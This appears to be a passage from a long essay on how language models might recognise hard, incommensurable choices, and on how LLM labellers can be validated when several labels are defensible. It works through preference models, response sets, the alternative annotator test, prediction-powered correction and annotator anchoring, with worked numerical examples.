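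There is some reason to be less pessimistic about the labels. When Messerli and Reuter turned the small improvement test into a questionnaire, people's answers differed sharply between a hard choice and a tie, so researchers may be able to get at the concept through ordinary questions. The same questions can be put to a model. (Whether enough people would answer them consistently is another matter.)

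Wang's practical claim would be wrong if a model could pick out, from choices it had never seen, the ones that informed people neither rank nor treat as ties. A test of this would also need to include easy choices, ties and cases of missing information, because otherwise a model that called every choice hard would pass. The examples would have to be new because a model that calls the dilemma of Sartre's student hard may only be repeating what philosophers have written about it.

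Wang also objects that predicting how people would label a choice is very different from deliberating about it. This difference matters if a machine is going to decide who gets the kidney, but it matters less for a labeller, which only has to produce correct labels.

### What forced choices leave out

Developers often train models on records of which of two options people preferred. Wang points out that the record looks the same whether somebody who chose Lisbon over Barcelona preferred Lisbon, picked it arbitrarily, or found the choice hard at first and then talked herself into a preference.

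The usual formula for learning from such records makes the loss precise. Goodman describes a common assumption that people choose an option with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its utility. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A chosen over B) = e^s(A) / (e^s(A) + e^s(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B))).

The formula gives each option a score, and only the difference between the scores matters. Suppose 100 people must choose between Lisbon and Barcelona, and they split 50 to 50. The formula then gives both cities the same score, whether everyone thinks the cities are equally good and picks at random, everyone finds the choice hard and picks at random, or half are devoted to Lisbon and half to Barcelona. A model that learned only these scores could not distinguish the three cases.

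More comparisons help, but the formula can't always represent what they show. Suppose we also offer a slightly cheaper trip to Lisbon. If the cities were tied, nearly everyone should now choose Lisbon. If people still split 50 to 50 between Barcelona and the cheaper trip, although 95 in 100 prefer the cheaper trip to the original one, then the cities were not tied. But no set of scores can match all three results, because the two even splits require both Lisbon trips to have the same score as Barcelona, and the 95 in 100 preference requires the Lisbon trips to have different scores.

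When each question has the same number of answers, the best-fitting scores are −0.66 for the original Lisbon trip, 0 for Barcelona and 0.66 for the cheaper Lisbon trip. These scores imply that 66 per cent of people prefer Barcelona to the original trip, and 66 per cent prefer the cheaper trip to Barcelona. But people were evenly split on both questions, so the formula has replaced the evidence against a tie with two preferences that the group did not show.

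The extra comparison still does not distinguish a hard choice from a divided public. If half of the people strongly prefer one city and half the other, a small discount will change few answers, and the results will look the same as if everyone found the choice hard. Researchers would have to ask the same people again or ask how they reached their answers, which they cannot do with a dataset of anonymous choices.

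Language models may still contain information about hard choices. Before they are trained on anyone's preferences, they are trained on novels, advice columns and philosophy, in which people describe being torn between two options. Training on forced choices adds nothing to that information and may make a model less likely to express it.

### Why uncertainty is not hardness

Since a model has a probability for each answer, it might seem that we could find hard choices by looking for even splits. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread:

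H = −Σ p log₂ p.

If a model gives each of two options a probability of 50 per cent, the entropy of its answer is 1 bit, the maximum for two options. The entropy is 0.47 bits at 90 and 10 per cent, and zero when the model is certain to give one answer.

Wang objects that high entropy could equally come from a tie or from ignorance. A model should be evenly split between two sealed envelopes of money, but more information would settle which to take.

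The kidney study shows that entropy can also be low when the choice is hard. When Llama and Gemini 1.5 Pro always picked the person labelled "Patient A", the entropy of their answers was zero, although they had no consistent preference about age and drinking. A model with a strict order of priority will also give low-entropy answers to every conflict between the features it ranks. A search for high entropy would miss these cases.

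Asking a model how confident it is has a similar weakness, because the model usually reports its confidence in a verdict. A labeller who knows both cities well and is fairly sure that the choice is hard could report the same low confidence as one who knows nothing about either city.

| Labeller | Lisbon is better | Barcelona is better | Equally good | Neither better nor equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
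| Knows both cities | 5% | 5% | 5% | 85% |
| Knows neither city | 45% | 45% | 5% | 5% |

If they can divide their confidence only between "Lisbon" and "Barcelona", both will give each city 50 per cent. With all four answers available, their replies differ greatly. So a researcher who wants a hardness label has to offer it as an answer, then check whether the model's confidence in that answer is informative. Entropy is still useful for choosing which items to send to people, since models tend to be less certain about items on which people disagree.

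### Several sets of weights

Wang also sketches a solution for optimisers, based on Hájek and Rabinowicz's idea that options are incommensurable when reasonable preferences rank them differently. The system has several sets of weights, each representing a reasonable way to balance the goals. If the same option scores highest under every set, the system chooses it. If the options score equally under every set, it reports a tie. If the sets rank the options differently, it reports a hard choice.

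In a small example, Lisbon scores 8 for affordability and 5 for architecture, and Barcelona scores 4 and 8. The system uses three weights for affordability (0.4, 0.5 and 0.6) and gives the rest to architecture. A slightly cheaper Lisbon trip scores 8.2 for affordability, and a much cheaper one scores 9.

| Weight on affordability | Barcelona | Lisbon | Lisbon, slightly cheaper | Lisbon, much cheaper |
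|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6.40 | 6.20 | 6.28 | 6.60 |
| 0.5 | 6.00 | 6.50 | 6.60 | 7.00 |
| 0.6 | 5.60 | 6.80 | 6.92 | 7.40 |

Barcelona wins at a weight of 0.4 and Lisbon wins at the other two weights, so the system reports a hard choice. The slightly cheaper Lisbon trip beats the original at every weight but still loses to Barcelona at 0.4, so the choice stays hard, as the small improvement test requires. The much cheaper Lisbon trip beats Barcelona at every weight, so the system chooses it.

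The result depends heavily on the range of weights. If the lowest weight were 0.45 instead of 0.4, Lisbon would score 6.35 and Barcelona 6.20. Lisbon would then score higher at every weight in the range, and the choice would no longer count as hard, although the cities hadn't changed. With only one weight, the system is the ordinary optimiser, which never classes a choice as hard. If every weight from 0 to 1 counts as reasonable, the system will class nearly every trade-off as hard, including the one between preventing the Holocaust and eating cake.

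Somebody therefore has to decide which weights are reasonable. Wang offers the proposal only as a conceptual sketch and does not say who should decide or how. Engineers could choose the weights, but then the hardness labels would reflect the engineers' views. The weights could instead come from a survey, with one set for each respondent, but then the system would report a hard choice whenever respondents disagreed, even if each of them found the choice easy. Wang wants to distinguish disagreement between people from hardness, and points out that a group of experts could agree completely that no exact set of weights is correct.

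Designers cannot tell a hard choice from uncertainty by the calculation alone. Engineers who believe there is one correct weight, but do not know what it is, might also try 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 and find that the answers conflict. Wang says this would be uncertainty, whereas in a hard choice there is no correct weight to find. What the label means therefore depends entirely on how the designers justify the weights.

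The system also allows few ties between different options, because two options that score differently on affordability can have equal totals at one weight but not at all three. If a traveller thinks that £50 off the fare exactly makes up for a duller hotel, the system would tell her that she faces a hard choice.

The proposal does at least make a testable prediction. Researchers could estimate a group's range of weights from some choices, then use that range to predict how large an improvement would settle other choices involving the same goals. If no single range fit both sets of choices, the proposal would be a poor description of what makes those choices hard.

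### Giving hard choices back to people

Ruth Chang thinks that a language model should hand hard choices to people, if it could detect them. In *Ruth Chang*, a 2026 interview with the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, she says that current systems are designed as if one option must be better or the two must be equal, so they force an answer when the options are on a par. She wants developers to change the basic design so that a system recognises these cases and presents them to people, who can then create a reason for one option by committing to it. She holds that a machine cannot do this for them.

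Chang's interviewer objects that such a system would make bad decisions only in hard cases, and that most cases are easy. Chang replies that the machine is like well-meaning parents who choose their child's career, spouse and city. These need not be bad choices, but the child ends up living the parents' version of her life.

This reply is strongest for choices that shape a person's life and weaker for choices such as where to go on holiday. Wang thinks picking Lisbon or Barcelona at random is entirely appropriate. Wang's main objection is that some choices must be made quickly. A driverless car may face many hard trade-offs between risks to different people, and returning each one to the driver would be dangerous and defeat the purpose of the car. Wang sees similar problems in automated trading, healthcare and war. People have also long relied on ordinary programs that cannot recognise hard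 choices, without demanding that they should.

Speed is rarely a problem in labelling, because a comment or a pair of answers can usually wait a day for a person to look at it, but cost may be a problem if a large share of the items are sent back to people. When an annotator does review a hard choice, committing herself to Patient A may give her a reason to choose A, but it gives the next annotator none. Recording "Patient A" as the gold label would turn one person's commitment into a standard for everyone, so the dataset should keep the hardness label next to her answer.

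Two kinds of evidence would count against Chang's proposal. If an existing language model could reliably separate hard choices from ties and easy choices, her claim that this requires a new basic design would be wrong. And if people mostly accepted whatever the system listed first when it returned a choice to them, the proposal would take up time without giving them the control over their lives that it is meant to provide.

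### Does moral truth form a system?

Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, gives a different reason to expect trouble. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested that models can overcome gaps and errors in their training text because true statements fit together in a "relatively simple web of truth". Queloz agrees that this works for a subject like geography. A model that has learned that Paris is west of Prague can infer that Prague is east of Paris, even if nobody wrote it down. If another text puts Paris east of Prague, the conflict reveals an error.

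Queloz doubts that truths about values fit together in this way. Value pluralists hold that there are many separate values, such as honesty and kindness, which conflict and have no common measure. Honesty can require you to tell a friend something while kindness requires you not to, and neither claim need be mistaken. Whichever value you follow, you may reasonably regret what you gave up. A model that treated the conflict as an error and removed it would represent morality less accurately than before.

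If so, models can't extend their moral knowledge beyond their training text as easily as they can extend their knowledge of geography. Queloz also thinks that the person who has to act has more left to decide. A model called Kaleido, for example, can list the values that matter in a situation, such as a lie told to protect a friend's feelings, and score each one for relevance. But its developers trained it on text from GPT-4, so the scores measure how likely GPT-4 was to mention each value. Even if a model perfectly predicted what its user considers relevant, she would still have to decide what is most important to her now.

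This argument is mainly about verdicts, and a hardness label may be easier to get right. Listing the values on each side is a first step for a model, but most conflicts between values are not hard choices. For example, the choice between keeping a promise to meet for lunch and saving a life is easy.

Some judgements about hard choices also constrain others. If Barcelona and Lisbon are incommensurable, a worse version of Lisbon cannot be better than Barcelona. If a small discount is enough to make Lisbon the better choice, a larger one should be too, as long as nothing else changes. A model could use these constraints to check its labels or fill in missing ones, as it could with geography. This is compatible with Queloz's claim, which is only that truths about values are partly unsystematic.

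At least for labels, how much structure there is remains an empirical question. Researchers could train a model on hardness labels for career choices and test it on medical decisions. If it did well on the unfamiliar choices, and the wording of the questions didn't reveal the answers, that would count against Queloz's pessimism about going beyond the training data. It would not affect the claim that the person who has to act must still decide what matters most. The kidney study can't serve as this test, because its models were trained and tested on the same kind of choice, and because each coin flip recorded that one person was undecided but nobody asked why.

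## How can a labeller be checked when several labels are defensible?

Researchers usually check a labeller on a few hundred items that several people have already labelled, and count how often it matches the gold label. If the score is high enough, they use the labeller on thousands of new items that no person will look at.

Checking a labeller against gold labels works well for spam, but on the cycle-lane comment, a labeller that misses the gold label may only have given the same answer as a reasonable minority. Because people disagree about such comments, even an ideal labeller would fall well short of a perfect score. Comparing the labeller with the share of people who chose each answer, and not just with the majority, removes part of the problem.

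But those shares come from people who could choose only one label. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, use the term "rating indeterminacy" for cases where a person thinks more than one label is reasonable. They trace it to two causes. The item may lack context, as when nobody can tell whether "the lot of them" means the councillors or the cyclists. Or the definition may be incomplete, as when it doesn't cover threats that nobody would take literally.

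### Forced choices and response sets

In a forced choice, a person picks the one label that fits best. A response set contains every label that the person thinks could reasonably apply. If the labels are "toxic" and "not toxic", the response set can be "toxic" alone, "not toxic" alone, or both.

Suppose 40 per cent of people accept only "not toxic" for the cycle-lane comment and 60 per cent accept either label. Everyone who accepts either picks "not toxic" when they have to choose one, perhaps because they don't like to accuse a stranger. Over many runs, Model A gives the same response sets in the same proportions. But when it accepts either label and has to choose one, it picks "toxic", perhaps because its developers trained it to be cautious. Model B accepts only "not toxic" on every run.

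| Labeller | Accepts only "not toxic" | Accepts either | Picks "toxic" when forced | Accepts "toxic" as reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 60% | 0% | 60% |
| Model A | 40% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Model B | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Model A makes the same judgements as people, but its forced choices differ from theirs by 60 percentage points. Model B matches every forced choice but rejects a label that most people find reasonable. The usual check would therefore select Model B. A comparison of the shares would also select it, because the Jensen–Shannon divergence from people's forced choices is zero for Model B and about 0.40 for Model A.

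Guerdan and colleagues argue that a judge should match people's response sets, because whoever uses the labels can then decide how to treat doubtful cases. A website for children might hide any comment that half its readers could reasonably call toxic, which would include this one. A forum for political argument might hide only comments that hardly anyone would accept as "not toxic". If the dataset contains only forced choices, each labeller has already settled the doubtful cases in their own way for both sites.

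### From a judgement to a recorded answer

A theorem in the same paper uses three quantities for a given item to separate real differences between people from error and from the effect of having to pick one label.

- θ* is the list of shares of people who hold each response set, meaning the set they would stand by after doing the task carefully. These are the real differences.
- E is a table of error probabilities. It gives the chance that someone who holds one response set records another, for example by overlooking a second reading of the comment.
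- F is a table of picking probabilities. It gives the chance that someone with a particular response set picks each label when only one is allowed.

If O is the list of shares that each label receives under forced choice, then

O = F(Eθ*).

In words, we start with the people who hold each response set, work out what they would record, and then work out which single label they would pick. Written as a sum, the share of people who pick label k is

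P(pick k) = Σ_v P(pick k | record v) × Σ_w P(record v | hold w) × P(hold w),

where v and w run over the possible response sets.

For the cycle-lane comment, θ* = (0, 0.4, 0.6), where the entries are the shares of people who accept only "toxic", only "not toxic", and either label. If one in ten of the people who accept either label overlook the harsher reading and record only "not toxic", the recorded shares are Eθ* = (0, 0.46, 0.54). These errors lower the share recorded as accepting "toxic" from 60 to 54 per cent. They can't be detected from the forced choices, which are still 0 per cent "toxic" and 100 per cent "not toxic", because everyone who records both labels picks "not toxic" when forced to choose one.

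Model A has the same θ*, and if we assume it makes no errors, the whole 60-point gap comes from F. If people resolved their doubts as Model A does, they would pick "toxic" 54 per cent of the time, and the remaining 6-point gap would be due entirely to error.

The theorem assumes that errors and forced picks depend on the item and the person's response set, but not on who the person is. Both assumptions are doubtful. Chew and colleagues' model, for example, allows for people who regularly miss sarcasm. The assumption about picks matters most when a researcher measures F on one group and applies it to another. If older people who accept either label tend to pick "toxic" and younger ones tend to pick "not toxic", an F estimated from students would misrepresent pensioners.

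### Why more forced choices don't help

A researcher can also work backwards from the forced choices to the response sets if she knows how likely someone who picked "not toxic" is to accept "toxic" as well. But she can't learn that probability from forced choices alone, however many people she asks. In the example, everybody picks "not toxic", which is consistent with nobody accepting "toxic" and with everybody accepting it.

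Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even when nobody makes errors, forced choices determine the response sets only if the task is fully specified, meaning it has exactly one answer for each possible response set. The number of possible response sets quickly outgrows the number of labels. Two labels allow 3 response sets, and a five-point scale allows 31.

Their first recommendation is therefore to specify the task fully where possible. The form could include a "maybe" option, with an instruction to use it whenever both labels are reasonable. Comparisons of two chatbot answers could include a tie. A tie suits answers of equal quality, but a labeller who thinks the answers are incommensurable may not want to call them equal, so the instructions would have to cover that case separately.

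Where this isn't practical, they recommend asking for response sets. That takes more effort per item and may cost more. The usual instruction, to select all options that "could reasonably apply", is also ambiguous. A person might select the labels she could accept herself, or those she thinks other sensible people could accept. Her answers would differ between the two readings if she has firm views but accepts that others can reasonably disagree.

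Like a coin flip, a response set with both labels in it has several possible causes, so it is not yet a hardness label.

### Scoring a response set

To compare response sets, Guerdan and colleagues record the share of people who include each label. For the cycle-lane comment, without errors, 60 per cent include "toxic" and 100 per cent include "not toxic". These shares add up to more than 100 per cent because one person can include both. The distance between a model and people is the sum of the squared gaps:

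(model's share for "toxic" − people's share)² + (model's share for "not toxic" − people's share)².

Model A scores 0, which is perfect. Model B scores (0 − 0.6)² + (1 − 1)² = 0.36. A model that ticked both labels for every comment would score (1 − 0.6)² + (1 − 1)² = 0.16. It does better than Model B here but is penalised for ticking a label that 40 per cent of people reject.

Coverage, a simpler measure, counts a label as correct if enough people accept it. With the threshold at half, both labels are correct for this comment, so no labeller can get it wrong. That describes the comment fairly, but a dataset full of such items could not be used to tell good labellers from bad ones.

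Another theorem in the paper shows that, unless one measure always rises when another does, the two measures will rank some pair of models differently for some human labels. Models A and B are such a pair. The theorem proves only that these reversals are possible, so experiments are needed to find out how often they happen in practice.

### Choosing the wrong judge

In the published version of the paper, Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models on 11 existing rating tasks. The judge chosen by its agreement with forced choices performed up to 31 per cent worse than the one chosen using response sets.

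The tasks included rating the toxicity of comments, rating the fluency and factual accuracy of summaries, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. In an earlier version of the paper, Guerdan and colleagues had each of eight models label every item ten times as a forced choice and ten times as a response set. They then considered two uses for the labels. One was filtering, where the model should hide the same items as people would. The other was estimating how common a property is, such as toxicity in a chatbot's answers.

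None of the datasets contained human response sets, so the researchers simulated them. They used a parameter, β, for the probability that someone who picked the negative label would also accept the positive one. If β is 0.3, 30 per cent of the people who picked "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic". The researchers tried a range of β values for people, based on the values they had measured for the models.

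On the toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first of eight models and Mistral Small seventh when they were ranked by agreement with forced choices. When they were ranked by the simulated response sets, Mistral Small came first, and Sonnet's filtering decisions were 30 per cent less consistent with people's than Mistral Small's were. On the fluency of summaries, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored better than the model with the smallest bias on one common measure of the distance between forced choices. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo would have added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries. On one of the sentence tasks, though, the judge that scored best on Cohen's kappa, the usual measure, was also the best at estimating how common the property was.

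Measures that compare whole distributions of forced choices did better than those that compare majority labels. The best of them, a version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, was nearly as good as using response sets until β reached about 0.2 or 0.3. Its result depends on which distribution comes first, and the main text of the earlier version contradicts an appendix caption about which order works better. Anyone who has to rely on this divergence should test both orders.

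The 31 per cent figure is the worst case, and it depends on the simulation's assumptions. The simulation used the same β for every item in a task, although someone who calls a polite comment "not toxic" is surely less likely to accept "toxic" than someone who calls an insult "not toxic". It also ignored people who picked "toxic" but would have accepted "not toxic". For the toxicity task, the researchers deliberately sampled comments on which people disagreed, where the choice of measure should matter most. The people in that dataset had an option that combined "no" with "unsure", while the models' option was "not toxic", so some of the difference between people and models may come from the answer options.

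The models answered both kinds of question, so their results don't depend on the simulation. On the fluency task, estimates of β ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 across models. The models therefore differ a great deal in how they turn a response set into a single pick, and people cannot resemble all of them.

For existing datasets of forced choices, Guerdan and colleagues suggest asking some people both questions about a small sample of items, using their answers to estimate β, and then correcting the rest of the data. In their tests, 200 or fewer pairs of answers worked almost as well as having response sets for every item. But these pairs were simulated too, with the same β for every item, as the correction assumes. The next experiment would be to ask real people both questions and check whether β stays steady across items.

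### Could the model replace one of the annotators?

In 2025, Calderon, Reichart and Dror proposed a different check, the alternative annotator test, which doesn't need a gold label. It leaves out one annotator at a time and checks whether the model matches the others as well as that person does.

Suppose a model, Ann and three other people label the same 100 comments. For each comment, the researcher counts how many of the other three people agree with Ann and how many agree with the model. The one with more agreement gets a point, and both get one if they tie. Ann and the model choose the same label on 70 comments, so both get a point for each of those. On the other 30, most of the three agree with the model 18 times and with Ann 12 times. The model scores 88 points and Ann scores 82.

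A lead of 6 points in 100 could easily be luck, since its standard error is about 5.4 points. But because a model is much cheaper than a person, the test allows it to be somewhat worse. The researcher sets a margin in advance, say 10 points, and tests only whether the model is worse than Ann by more than that. With its 6-point lead, the model is 16 points above that limit, or about three standard errors, so it passes against Ann. If the 18 and the 12 were the other way round, it would be only 4 points above the limit and would fail. The researcher repeats the comparison for each annotator, corrects for the number of comparisons, and accepts the model if it passes against at least half of them.

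The test is fairer than comparing a model with a gold label that the annotators helped to create, because the left-out person's labels don't count towards the standard that she and the model are judged against. If the model passes, replacing an annotator with it should not make the panel's labels much less typical.

This test assumes that the annotators are worth matching. If they all label at random, the model agrees with the others as often as any annotator does, so it passes if there are enough items. The annotators must also represent the people whose judgements matter, and the test items must resemble the ones the model will label later.

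A model that always gives the popular answer has an advantage here too. If 70 per cent of people choose Patient A in every pair, the model will get a point on about 94 per cent of the pairs, and a typical person on about 76 per cent. Replacing the whole panel with copies of the model would remove the views of the other 30 per cent, so passing the test is a reason to replace one annotator but not all of them.

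The problem with forced choices also affects this test. On comments like the cycle-lane one, Model A would fail and Model B would pass. A researcher could avoid this by collecting response sets and scoring how closely they overlap, since the test works with any measure of similarity.

### Correcting an estimate with a human sample

Many researchers don't need every label to be right. They want a total or an average, such as the share of comments on a site that people would call toxic. In that case, they can use a model's labels for everything and a small human sample to correct for the model's bias. One family of such methods goes by the name of prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form,

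corrected share = model's share for all items + (human share − model's share for the sample).

Suppose a model labels 30 per cent of 10,000 comments as toxic. The researcher picks 500 of the comments at random and has a person label each one without seeing the model's label. The model labelled 160 of these as toxic (32 per cent), and people labelled 120 as toxic (24 per cent). The model's share is 8 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 30 − 8 = 22 per cent.

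The precision of the correction depends on how often the model and the people disagree. Suppose the model called 50 of the sampled comments toxic that people did not, and people called 10 toxic that the model did not. The 95 per cent margin of error is then about 3 points either way. If the researcher had used only the 500 human labels, the estimate would have been 24 per cent, with a margin of about 3.7 points. The model's 10,000 labels therefore improved precision as much as about 300 extra human labels would have. If there had been only 5 disagreements in each direction, the model's labels would have improved it as much as about 4,000 extra human labels.

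The method saves least on subjective tasks, where disagreements are common. If the model disagrees with people often enough, the simple formula does worse than the human sample alone, and the researcher should give the model's labels less weight. The method's great advantage over trusting a model that scored well in a check is that the estimate is sound even if the model is poor, as long as the human sample is random and reasonably large. The margin of error grows to reflect the model's mistakes.

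The correction applies only to the total, because the researcher knows that the model calls too many comments toxic but not which ones. The correction may also fail for part of the data. If the model overestimates toxicity only in comments written in slang, subtracting 8 points everywhere will make the estimate for plainly written comments worse.

The correction cannot repair the human labels either. Suppose every comment on a site divides people as the cycle-lane comment does, and Model A has labelled them all. When forced to choose, it labels 60 per cent of them "toxic". The human sample contains only "not toxic", because people pick that label when they accept either, so the corrected estimate is 60 + (0 − 60) = 0 per cent. This is right if the researcher wants to know what people would pick. But if she wants to know how often people find "toxic" a reasonable label, the answer is 60 per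 cent, and the correction has replaced a figure that was right by luck with one that is 60 points too low. Collecting response sets from the 500 people solves this, because the same formula then gives 60 + (60 − 60) = 60 per cent.

### Trying prompts until one works

A researcher who chooses the best of several prompts should test it on comments that played no part in the choice, because its winning score is likely to overestimate its accuracy. Suppose a researcher tries 50 prompts on 100 comments with gold labels, and each prompt would match 75 per cent of gold labels in the long run. If their scores varied independently, the highest-scoring prompt would match about 85 per cent. Scores on the same comments tend to rise and fall together, so the actual overestimate would be smaller.

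The danger is greater when the researcher can see the final result. Suppose she wants to know whether one party's politicians write more toxic posts than another's, and there is no difference. If each combination of model and prompt had an independent 5 per cent chance of producing a significant difference, 14 attempts would give her a better than even chance of at least one false finding. Reiter and colleagues' seven models and 12 designs, all of them reasonable, would allow 84 attempts.

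In practice, systematic errors may matter more than chance. Suppose people would call 20 per cent of each party's posts toxic, but a particular prompt leads the model to count sarcasm as toxicity, and one party's posts are more sarcastic. The model labels 24 per cent of that party's posts as toxic and 20 per cent of the other's. With 3,000 posts from each party, the difference is nearly four standard errors, so it looks like strong evidence that the parties differ in toxicity. With 30,000 posts from each, it would look stronger still. A second researcher who ran the same prompt would get the same result.

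This needn't involve dishonesty. A researcher who gets a surprising result may reread the prompt, find a real flaw and rewrite it. But if she rereads the prompt only when she is surprised, she will keep the flaws that support what she expected. A new prompt takes a minute to write and a few pounds to run, so she can try dozens in an afternoon, which was never possible with a team of research assistants.

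Writing down the model, the prompt and the method of analysis before seeing any results removes most of this freedom. Reporting the result for every reasonable design lets readers see whether it depends on the one chosen. The human sample also helps if it covers each group being compared. In the sarcasm example, 250 human labels for each party would show the researcher how uncertain the finding was. If the model and people disagreed as often as in the earlier example, the corrected difference between the parties would have a margin of error of about 6 points, so a gap of 4 points would no longer be evidence of a difference. She should still choose the prompt first, because she could also mislead readers by calculating many corrected estimates and publishing only her favourite.

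### Showing people the model's answer first

Having people review a model's labels is, or at least seems, quicker than having them start from nothing. But people who see a suggestion tend to stay close to it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) ran an experiment with 410 crowd workers and more than 7,000 annotations to test how anchoring affects subjective labels.

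The workers read excerpts from community discussions in New York and Boston and marked their themes, such as vaccine hesitancy or housing. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme was included in the gold label if at least three chose it. Some workers saw no suggestions. Others saw GPT-4's suggestions as a plain list, as a list described as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the form. The researchers also ran a version with suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B.

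People followed the suggestions so often that the overall distribution of labels changed significantly. When Schroeder and colleagues used the resulting gold labels to evaluate the models, their measured performance also rose significantly, even though the models' answers had not changed.

This effect could be large. Suppose 60 per cent of people would call a comment toxic if they labelled it unaided, and the model suggests "not toxic". The majority label from five unaided people will match the model's about 32 per cent of the time. If seeing the suggestion changes the answer of a quarter of the people who would have said "toxic", only 45 per cent will still say it. The majority label will then match the model's about 59 per cent of the time, so the model's score on comments like this one almost doubles because about one person in seven changed their answer.

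The suggestions didn't save time either. Workers on the New York excerpts took 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's, though part of the increase may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. With suggestions, workers felt more confident and said they understood the task better, so a team that relied on its annotators' confidence would have thought the suggestions were improving the labels.

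A worker might miss a theme in a long excerpt and agree that it is there after seeing it suggested. The experiment can't distinguish this from deference, because the themes have no independently correct labels. Workers who saw suggestions failed questions that checked their understanding no more often than those who didn't. But Schroeder and colleagues had chosen these questions because nearly everyone agreed about them, so the questions couldn't show whether workers were deferring to suggestions on the excerpts that were open to argument.

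A better test would show different people different defensible suggestions for the same excerpt. If a suggestion only reminded people of what they had missed, most of them should end up with similar labels. If they instead adopted whichever label was suggested to them, their agreement with the model would not be evidence that it was right.

Anchoring also undermines the statistical correction. In the earlier example, the model's share was 8 points higher than people's. If annotators who saw the model's labels first had moved halfway towards them, the measured gap would have been 4 points, and the corrected estimate would have been 26 per cent instead of 22. The margin of error would also have been narrower, because the annotators would have disagreed with the model less often. People whose labels will serve as a check should therefore record their own answer before they see the model's. If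 they then change it, the dataset can keep both answers to show how much the model's label affected them.

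## Could a test set of hard choices be validated?

A researcher can learn how people divide over the cycle-lane comment by collecting enough careful answers from the public, but has no outside fact against which to check the label "these options are incommensurable". Testing whether a model recognises hard choices therefore requires a set of choices already sorted into hard ones, ties and clear preferences, and some reason to believe the sorting is right.

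Wang thinks it matters whether a decision-maker can recognise hard choices. If Sartre's student had formed a preference easily, we would suspect that something was wrong with him, and Wang expects people to similarly distrust a machine that never finds a choice hard. But Wang gives three reasons to doubt that anyone could collect the labels in practice.

### Obstacles to collecting the labels

Wang is right that existing records of what people chose rarely distinguish incommensurability from a tie or from uncertainty, but researchers can collect new records that include a slightly improved option, which is how Wang's paper separates hard choices from ties. Uncertainty is harder to rule out. Researchers can state the relevant facts and ask the person whether she needs to know anything else to decide. If she asks whether the student's mother has other relatives nearby, they can tell her and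 repeat the questions. This won't rule out a hidden ranking of the kind epistemicists believe in, so the label should mean only that informed people neither rank the options nor treat them as tied.

Ordinary respondents may also lack the concept of incommensurability. Wang considers offering "incommensurable" as an answer alongside "equally good", but objects that respondents would need rigorous conceptual training to use it properly. That is a good reason to avoid the word, but respondents don't need the concept to take the small improvement test, which only asks them to compare A with B, A+ with B, and A+ with A. Messerli and Reuter found that people answer these questions very differently for a hard choice and a tie. Asking about A+ and A first, or on another day, might stop people from saying "neither" a third time out of habit.

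Philosophers do have the concept, but Wang objects that a small panel of experts would be unrepresentative and lack democratic legitimacy. One answer is for philosophers to write the choices and check that each improvement counts in the right respect, and for a random sample of the public to answer the questions.

How much representativeness matters depends on what the label means. If Raz or Chang is right, hardness is a fact about the options, and a large sample of the public could be wrong about it. If the label records what the public finds hard, only the public's answers count. Legitimacy matters most when developers use the labels to train machines that make decisions for other people, and less for a test set, unless developers start training models to pass it.

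### How well would three questions work?

Suppose a person answers the three questions about 1,000 choices, of which 100 are hard for her, 300 are ties and 600 are clear. The test flags a choice as hard if she says that neither A nor B is better, that neither A+ nor B is better, and that A+ is better than A. Each answer has an independent 10 per cent chance of being wrong. To be cautious, assume that when she wrongly compares A or A+ with B on a tie or a clear case, her answer is "neither" unless "neither" is correct.

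- On a hard choice, all three answers must be right, so the test flags it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. That gives about 73 flags.
- On a tie, she must wrongly say "neither" about A+ and B and get the other two answers right. The probability is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.081, which gives about 24 flags.
- On a clear case, she must wrongly say "neither" twice. The probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009, which gives about 5 flags.

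The test therefore catches 73 per cent of the hard choices, and about 71 per cent of the choices it flags are hard. It flags 103 choices in total, close to the true number of 100, because the 30 or so false flags roughly offset the 27 hard choices it misses. So a plausible total is no evidence that the individual labels are right.

One remedy is to ask each question on three occasions and take the majority answer. If each answer has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that at least two of the three are wrong is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8 per cent.

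| Error rate per answer | Hard choices flagged, asked once | Flagged choices that are hard, asked once | Hard choices flagged, majority of three | Flagged choices that are hard, majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 85% | 98% | 98% |
| 10% | 73% | 71% | 92% | 92% |
| 20% | 51% | 47% | 72% | 70% |

Repetition doesn't correct mistakes that a person makes every time. In Messerli and Reuter's comparison of two fitness clubs, 23 per cent of the people who had ranked neither club higher still ranked neither higher after one became a dollar better. If people make that mistake on 23 per cent of ties, and the other error rates stay at 10 per cent, 54 per cent of flagged choices will be hard. If the same people ignore the dollar every time, asking three times raises the figure only to 58 per cent.

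A larger improvement would break more ties, but it might also settle some hard choices. Researchers could therefore try several sizes, such as one, five and twenty extra days of holiday. The smallest improvement the person cares about should break a tie but leave a hard choice unsettled, though a larger one might settle it.

The accuracy of the flags also depends on the mix of choices. If 2 per cent of the choices are hard, 30 per cent are ties and the rest are clear, only 32 per cent of those flagged as hard after a single round of questions with 10 per cent errors will be hard. It would be better to screen for likely candidates first and then ask the repeated questions about those.

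Asking many people whether a choice is hard gives a more informative label than asking one person. In Messerli and Reuter's study of law and art, 20 of the 99 participants gave all three answers. With a 10 per cent error rate, we would expect about 8 to do so if everyone saw a tie, and about 1 if everyone had a clear preference. If some people found the choice hard and the rest had a clear preference, we estimate that about 27 found it hard, because the test misses some of them. We could then label the choice "hard for about a quarter of people".

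### Evidence without an answer key

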